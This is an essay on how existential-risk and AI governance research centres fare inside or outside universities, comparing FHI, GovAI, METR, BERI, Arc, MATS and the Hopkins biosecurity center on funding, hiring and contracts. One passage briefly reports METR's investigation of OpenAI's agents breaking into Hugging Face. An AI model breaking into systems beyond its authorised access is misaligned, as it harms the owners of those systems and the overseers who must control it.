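The comparison isn't fair, though. GovAI worked on AI governance, which governments suddenly cared about after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. FHI still had a governance team after the split, but it also had philosophers calculating the limits of what any future civilization could achieve, and demand for that work did not rise nearly as much. GovAI also avoided FHI's scandal over Bostrom's email. Many AI policy groups have grown since 2022, including some at universities, so GovAI might have grown at Oxford too if the faculty had let it hire.

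But the faculty had frozen FHI's hiring, and a team inside FHI could not have grown to 40 people under a long freeze, however interested governments were. GovAI's history shows at most that leaving removed this obstacle, not that independent institutes do better than university centers that are free to hire.

The GovAI fellowship's effect on its alumni's careers is also hard to judge. About 60 percent have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship, and others are studying for degrees or working in related fields. Recent fellows have gone to the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. However, if all 18,000 applications in 2025 were for the fellowships, GovAI chose about one applicant in 220, and people who pass such a selection tend to find good jobs anyway. GovAI could learn more about this effect by following up with the applicants it narrowly rejected.

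### Standing from technical work

GovAI started with the reputations its members had made at Oxford. METR, the nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, began as a team at another nonprofit and never had a university's reputation to draw on. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have nevertheless published estimates of how fast similar measures are growing.

In August 2026 METR published an investigation into how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had given METR access to its records, presumably because it wanted investigators who could understand what the agents had done and whom outsiders would believe. METR had shown it could do this sort of work by testing AI systems for years.

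Technical standing has its own weakness, because METR can investigate a company's internal records only if the company agrees. A university team would have the same problem, but its members could go back to teaching if a company stopped cooperating. An institute that exists to test AI systems might struggle to survive without access to them.

This route is also much easier for some subjects than for others. Someone who doubts METR's measurements can run similar tests, but a philosopher who argues that the distant future matters enormously can't offer such a test, and may need a university post or a respected journal to be heard by people who don't already agree.

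### What the institutes do without

GovAI's fellowships last three months and don't lead to a degree, and the institute depends on universities to train the people it hires. For example, Garfinkel and the head of its training programs both have Oxford doctorates. An institute could operate this way for a long time, but only while universities keep producing people who know enough about AI and politics to be useful.

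Visas are a smaller problem for GovAI than they would be for a new nonprofit. GovAI's staff costs include visa fees, and its two hiring specialists can learn the rules. A group of four people would have to learn them while also doing the research.

In its annual report, GovAI thanks Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and people who gave through two donation websites. None of these funders is a public research council. GovAI says it also received money from CSER co-founder Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in its early days. *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry on an effective altruism wiki, lists almost $3 million from Open Philanthropy as of July 2022 and a little over $770,000 from two other funders. Open Philanthropy therefore gave about 80 percent of the listed money, though the list leaves out at least one early donor.

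GovAI doesn't say how much each funder gave in 2025. If one of them supplied half of the $11.9 million and then stopped, the institute would have to return to its 2024 budget with ten more staff and new offices in two expensive cities. Most of its employees don't have a university department to go back to. After FTX collapsed, some nonprofits had to repay money as well as replace it.

A nonprofit's board is supposed to oversee decisions like these. All five members of GovAI's board had connections with the center or with FHI before they joined. Toby Ord, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were on its advisory board when it relaunched, Jeffrey Ding was an affiliate, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had worked at FHI. They know the subject well, and several have university jobs that don't depend on GovAI. But they are less likely than outsiders to ask whether the institute's whole approach is mistaken.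 FHI found that an Oxford faculty contains many people who would ask.

An independent institute can arrange some outside checks for itself. In December 2025 GovAI's Luca Righetti published an estimate of how AI could affect bioterrorism. He supposed that AI made it possible for another 10 percent of science graduates to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them to plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. He put the cost at 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about

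$$\frac{12{,}000}{0.01-0.0015} \approx 1.4 \text{ million}$$

deaths per epidemic. Six experts and five "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, reviewed the report and arrived at similar middle estimates. All their forecasts were very uncertain.

This review was more demanding than the one many journal papers get, because the reviewers had to give their own numbers. But GovAI could presumably have published the report whatever the reviewers said, so the arrangement works well only as long as the institute wants to know whether it is wrong.

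### The institutes that disappeared

Successful independent institutes are easy to name. One is the Institute for Advanced Study, where Albert Einstein worked, which is in Princeton but doesn't belong to Princeton University. Hardly anyone has heard of the institutes that ran out of money after three years. A comparison that includes only famous institutes will make independence look safer than it is, an error known as survivorship bias.

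Let $s$ be the share of new institutes that survive, and $f$ the share of failed institutes that leave enough of a record for someone to find later. If all the survivors are easy to find, the survival rate will appear to be

$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)f}.$$

Nobody seems to have counted the existential-risk nonprofits that closed, and leaving out failures makes survival look more common than it is. As a hypothetical example, if only a quarter of institutes survived and a fifth of the failures left a record, a researcher who counted every institute they could find would conclude that 62.5 percent survived.

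A university center usually leaves more behind when it closes than a small nonprofit does. Oxford's research archive still holds FHI's 2008 report on copying a human brain into software, though many of the links to FHI's web pages in Sandberg's 92-page history of the institute go to copies saved by the Internet Archive. Oxford also had to answer journalists' questions about why it had closed the institute. When a small nonprofit fails, it may stop paying for its website, and its former staff have little reason to write its history.

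FHI and the Global Priorities Institute were among the best-known centers of their kind, and both closed. Comparing them with GovAI and METR, which thrived, means comparing two prominent failures with two prominent successes. Grant databases would be a better starting point because they list institutes that received money before anyone knew which ones would last. A researcher could check how many of the groups that Open Philanthropy funded for this work in, say, 2018 still exist. This would still miss institutes that never got a grant.

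## Can a center combine a university's standing with its own administration?

When the AI governance team left Oxford, it gained control of its own hiring but had to build an administration and manage without a university's degrees and professorships. Some groups have tried to keep the advantages of both arrangements by dividing the work between a university and a separate nonprofit. These hybrids take at least four forms. The table shows how each usually works, though contracts can change most of the details.

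| Arrangement | Who employs the staff | Who pays | Who owns the results | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nonprofit supplies help to a university group | The university employs the researchers, and the nonprofit employs the helpers | The group's funders and the nonprofit's donors | The university or its researchers, but helpers' contracts decide who owns their work | The group, the nonprofit or the university |
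| A foundation supports a university center | The university, apart from any staff of the foundation's own | The center's funders and the foundation's donors | The university or its researchers | The university can close the center, and the foundation can stop paying |
| An independent institute's researchers also hold university posts | The institute | The institute | Whoever the institute and the university agree on | The institute can end the job, and the university can end the post |
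| A program starts at a university and leaves | Often an outside nonprofit, then the program itself | Donors | Often the participants, unless they sign their rights away | The university at first, then the program's own board |

### Hiring around the university

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is an American charity that gives university researchers free administrative help. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded it in 2017, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* page. One of the first groups it helped was the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The center was arranging a conference at short notice and outside office hours, when university staff weren't available, so BERI hired an event coordinator. It also lent the center a web developer, who took over a website from a student and usually made changes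 the same day.

BERI (2017) wrote in a grant proposal that it typically tried people out on small projects for two months before offering them larger ones. FHI had to use two- or three-year contracts to take similar chances on people at Oxford. BERI also wanted to hire engineers to turn the Berkeley center's theoretical algorithms into working software. Young academics get little credit for that kind of work, but it can help an engineer get a job in industry.

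By April 2026, BERI was supporting more than 115 collaborations in 15 countries, and it reported over $8.26 million in grants for 2025. Many of the jobs are small. For example, it was hiring an assistant for a Princeton robotics laboratory for ten hours a week, at $35 to $50 an hour. The job was initially for six months, and any extension depended on raising more money, so the assistant would have even less security than a typical university researcher.

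BERI was also looking for a deputy director who would eventually run it. The job combined finance, legal work, personnel and compliance with several countries' rules, which BERI said would be five or six jobs at a larger organization. Like FHI, BERI relied on a few overworked administrators, but losing one of BERI's could hurt more than a hundred research groups.

BERI's users seem to value its help. In a January 2022 survey, BERI reported that without its help, 35 percent of the projects it had supported would not have happened, and another 54 percent would have gone more slowly or taken more of the researchers' time. Only 28 of the 58 people it asked replied, and it had mostly asked people it had helped recently, so the figures probably overstate its usefulness.

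Funders sometimes divide a grant so that BERI can spend part of it. In 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $380,800 for a student fellowship at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)*. About $245,000 was for the university and about $136,000 was for BERI. At a hypothetical overhead rate of 20 percent, sending the whole grant to the university would have cost another $27,000. A university might reasonably object to losing this money if it still has to provide the rooms.

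Open Philanthropy described BERI's services as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". But BERI can't renew a postdoc's university contract or appoint a professor. FHI was already discussing small projects with BERI in 2017, but this did not prevent the later freeze on FHI's own posts.

### FHI's foundation

FHI's leaders also set up their own charity, the Future of Humanity Foundation. They incorporated it in March 2020 and registered it that November, according to the Charity Commission's *Future of Humanity Foundation* page. Bostrom chaired the trustees, who included Jaan Tallinn and FHI's Tanya Singh. The foundation was legally separate from Oxford, so it could raise and spend money without the faculty's approval.

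In the year to March 2022 the foundation received about £270,000 and spent about £73,000, less than it might cost to employ one researcher for a year. It could have offered jobs to people whose Oxford contracts were ending, but it would have needed far more money to replace the institute. Oxford still held FHI's unspent grants, and anyone who moved to the foundation's payroll would have lost their Oxford post.

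The foundation, which exists to spare researchers from a university's bureaucracy, also had administrative trouble. It filed its accounts for 2022 on time, but in May 2026 the Charity Commission's *Governance Future of Humanity Foundation* page showed its reporting as 850 days overdue. The foundation still needed someone to file its accounts, and perhaps nobody else had time after Singh left FHI in June 2022.

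The founders were wise to give the foundation broad purposes. It can support any educational project on humanity's long-term survival, so it still had a legal purpose after Oxford closed FHI. A foundation that existed only to support FHI would have had to change its purposes or close.

### Professors on another payroll

The Arc Institute in Palo Alto, California, is a good example of an institute that employs scientists while universities make them professors, though its biomedical research is unrelated to existential risk. Its partners are Stanford, Berkeley, and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). It opened in 2021 with more than $650 million from its founding donors, according to UCSF (2021).

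The Arc Institute employs its main researchers, called core investigators, for renewable eight-year terms. It pays their full salaries and laboratory costs, so they don't have to keep applying for grants. They can also hold faculty posts at the partner universities, whose doctoral students can work in their laboratories. According to UCSF (2023), the biophysicist Hani Goodarzi kept his professorship when he took a post at Arc and arranged to move his laboratory there.

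Under this arrangement, FHI's director would have had administrators who worked for him, and its researchers could still have called themselves Oxford academics. The university also benefits, because someone else pays for a productive laboratory that trains its students.

However, departments at Stanford decide whom to appoint to the faculty (Stanford University, 2021). This arrangement suits a distinguished biologist, whose work a biology department can judge. It would have helped FHI's philosophers much more than its recruits without conventional academic careers. A department might also hesitate to give a professorship to someone whose main employer it doesn't control.

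Arc is also very expensive. An endowment of $650 million would provide $26 million a year at 4 percent, more than twice what GovAI spent in 2025. Arc had appointed only nine core investigators by October 2025. Philosophers don't need biology laboratories, so an existential-risk institute could copy the arrangement for much less. But its donors would still have to promise eight years of salaries to make the jobs as secure.

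### A program that outgrew its university

MATS trains people to do AI safety research by pairing them with experienced mentors. It began in 2021 as a two-month program of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $195,000 to support the first cohort. About a year later it gave nearly $3.6 million for the third cohort, more than half of it through BERI and the rest through another nonprofit, AI Safety Support.

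Open Philanthropy's grants for the first four cohorts, plus one it made through the AI company Conjecture in April 2023, totaled about $6.7 million. None of these grants went to Stanford, so the program could grow eighteenfold in a year without asking a university finance office to handle the extra money.

MATS now describes itself as independent. It became so by the summer of 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, an unofficial source. Its chief executive, Ryan Kidd, is a former researcher for the Stanford initiative. Impala's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* page lists a company called MATS Research among BERI's recent grantees, so the program can evidently now receive money in its own name.

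MATS was unusually easy to move because it had no laboratory, awarded no degree, ran cohorts that finished within months, and already had its money outside Stanford. FHI would have had to move all its money and staff out of Oxford at once. A founder who might want to leave later would benefit from keeping some money outside the university from the start.

### Can a center change universities?

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has moved twice. D. A. Henderson, who helped eradicate smallpox, founded it at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore in 1998 as the Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies. In 2003 its leaders accepted an unsolicited offer from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC). CIDRAP News' *Johns Hopkins biodefense experts head in new direction* (2003) reports that they said they wanted to test their ideas in a working health system and that the center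 had to at least double in size. UPMC also promised what they called a "generous endowment".

Everyone agreed to go. A Hopkins spokesman counted four full-time faculty members and 16 administrative staff. UPMC (2003) counted eight faculty members, perhaps including part-timers, and said all eight would receive posts at the University of Pittsburgh. The center got its own board, and its chief executive reported directly to UPMC's president. Its headquarters stayed in Baltimore, so the staff did not have to relocate.

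*Hopkins Biodefense Center staff leaves for University of Pittsburgh* (Bhansali, 2003) reported that Hopkins was creating an umbrella institute for its biodefense work that same week, after more than a year of discussions. The new institute was supposed to include the center. The center's leaders may have disliked that plan, though they didn't give it as a reason for leaving. Hopkins hadn't decided what to do with the center, which now had no staff.

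The team returned to Hopkins in January 2017 to extend its reach in global health, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the announcement. The change of host apparently didn't deter Open Philanthropy, as the center announced a three-year, $16 million grant from it three weeks later (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Open Philanthropy Project Awards $16 Million to Center for Health Security*, 2017).

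The center's leaders kept their influence too. Tara O'Toole, who ran the center at UPMC, became an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, and her deputy, Thomas Inglesby, succeeded her as director, according to the Pitt Chronicle's *Thomas V. Inglesby Named Director of UPMC Center for Biosecurity*. Inglesby returned to Hopkins with the center and joined the White House's COVID-19 team in December 2021 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2021). Both were well known before the first move, so their influence can't be credited entirely to either host.

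This center had advantages that FHI lacked. Its leaders were doctors whom another medical school could easily appoint, and its new host wanted the whole team. FHI considered moving to another Oxford faculty, but no other institution seems to have made it an offer like UPMC's. The Hopkins case shows that a center can survive a change of host if its people leave together and the new host gives them academic posts.

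### Two employers, two sets of rules

Splitting a center between two organizations creates problems that neither would have alone. At Princeton, a professor will direct BERI's assistant, but BERI will sign the contract and pay the wages. If the professor and BERI disagree about the assistant's work, only BERI can end the contract. If the assistant loses confidential data, the university could blame BERI, and BERI could say the professor was in charge. Each organization's insurer might then refuse to pay.

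Getting access to data can also cause delays. A university employee can often use a colleague's data without a new contract, while an outsider may need a formal agreement. If a nonprofit hired a programmer within a week, the programmer would wait seven more weeks for the data at Penn State's typical speed.

Ownership is harder still, because a researcher may promise the same invention to two organizations. In the late 1980s, a Stanford researcher who had agreed to assign his inventions to the university went to learn a technique at Cetus, a biotechnology company, and signed a form there that immediately transferred his rights to the company. Stanford later patented a way of measuring HIV that grew out of this work and sued Roche, which had bought the relevant part of Cetus. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled against the university. Even at a college where academics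 own their work, such as Emerson College, the college must collect the rights from every contributor before promising them to a funder.

A nonprofit can also control how a center spends its money. Many small projects with no legal identity rely on a fiscal sponsor, as GovAI did at first. The POISE Foundation, which sponsors projects in Pittsburgh, keeps "control and discretion" over how they use the money. A center that moves its money to such a sponsor no longer needs a dean's permission to spend it, but it may need the sponsor's.

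A donor's problems can also affect other groups that share a nonprofit. BERI announced in a post on the EA Forum that it was returning all its money from FTX. If a nonprofit has to repay a donor from its general reserves, groups that donor never funded could lose some support.

### What to put in writing

A center inside a university can't make a binding contract with it, because legally they are the same organization. The funder, a separate foundation, or some other outside party has to sign instead. The best time to sign is before the university accepts the first large grant, while it still has something to gain by agreeing. The funder should ask for prompt hiring but not for the power to choose staff, which was the mistake of the Koch agreements at George Mason.

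No university is likely to promise to keep a center forever. But the agreement could settle these points, each of which has caused trouble:

- How many posts the university will fill each year, and how quickly. FHI's largest grant was £6 million up front and up to £7.3 million earmarked for recruiting staff, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). Slow hiring left much of it unspent.
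- Who can freeze hiring or fundraising, for how long, and who hears an appeal. It's still unclear whether the faculty or the university decided on FHI's freeze.
- Who acts for the center when its director can't. Bostrom's suspension reportedly left FHI's staff unable to discuss its future with Oxford.
- Which outside jobs the director may hold. GovAI said it left Oxford because Allan Dafoe couldn't work there and at DeepMind.
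- Who owns inventions, code and data, with the same wording in every agreement that a researcher signs. Stanford lost its case because the wording of two agreements differed.
- Who controls the center's name and website. FHI lost the ability to update its own site in 2022, and the Hopkins center came home with "UPMC" still in its web address, as Baltimore Fishbowl noticed.
- Who pays if a donor goes bankrupt. Effective Ventures agreed to repay its FTX money, and a center that keeps its funds in a shared charity needs to know whether they could go toward such a bill.
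- How much notice the university will give before closing the center, and whom it will tell. One FHI researcher found out from an IT worker who wanted his computer back.
- Where unspent money goes if the center closes or moves. FHI would have had to ask the university it was leaving to pay for its departure.
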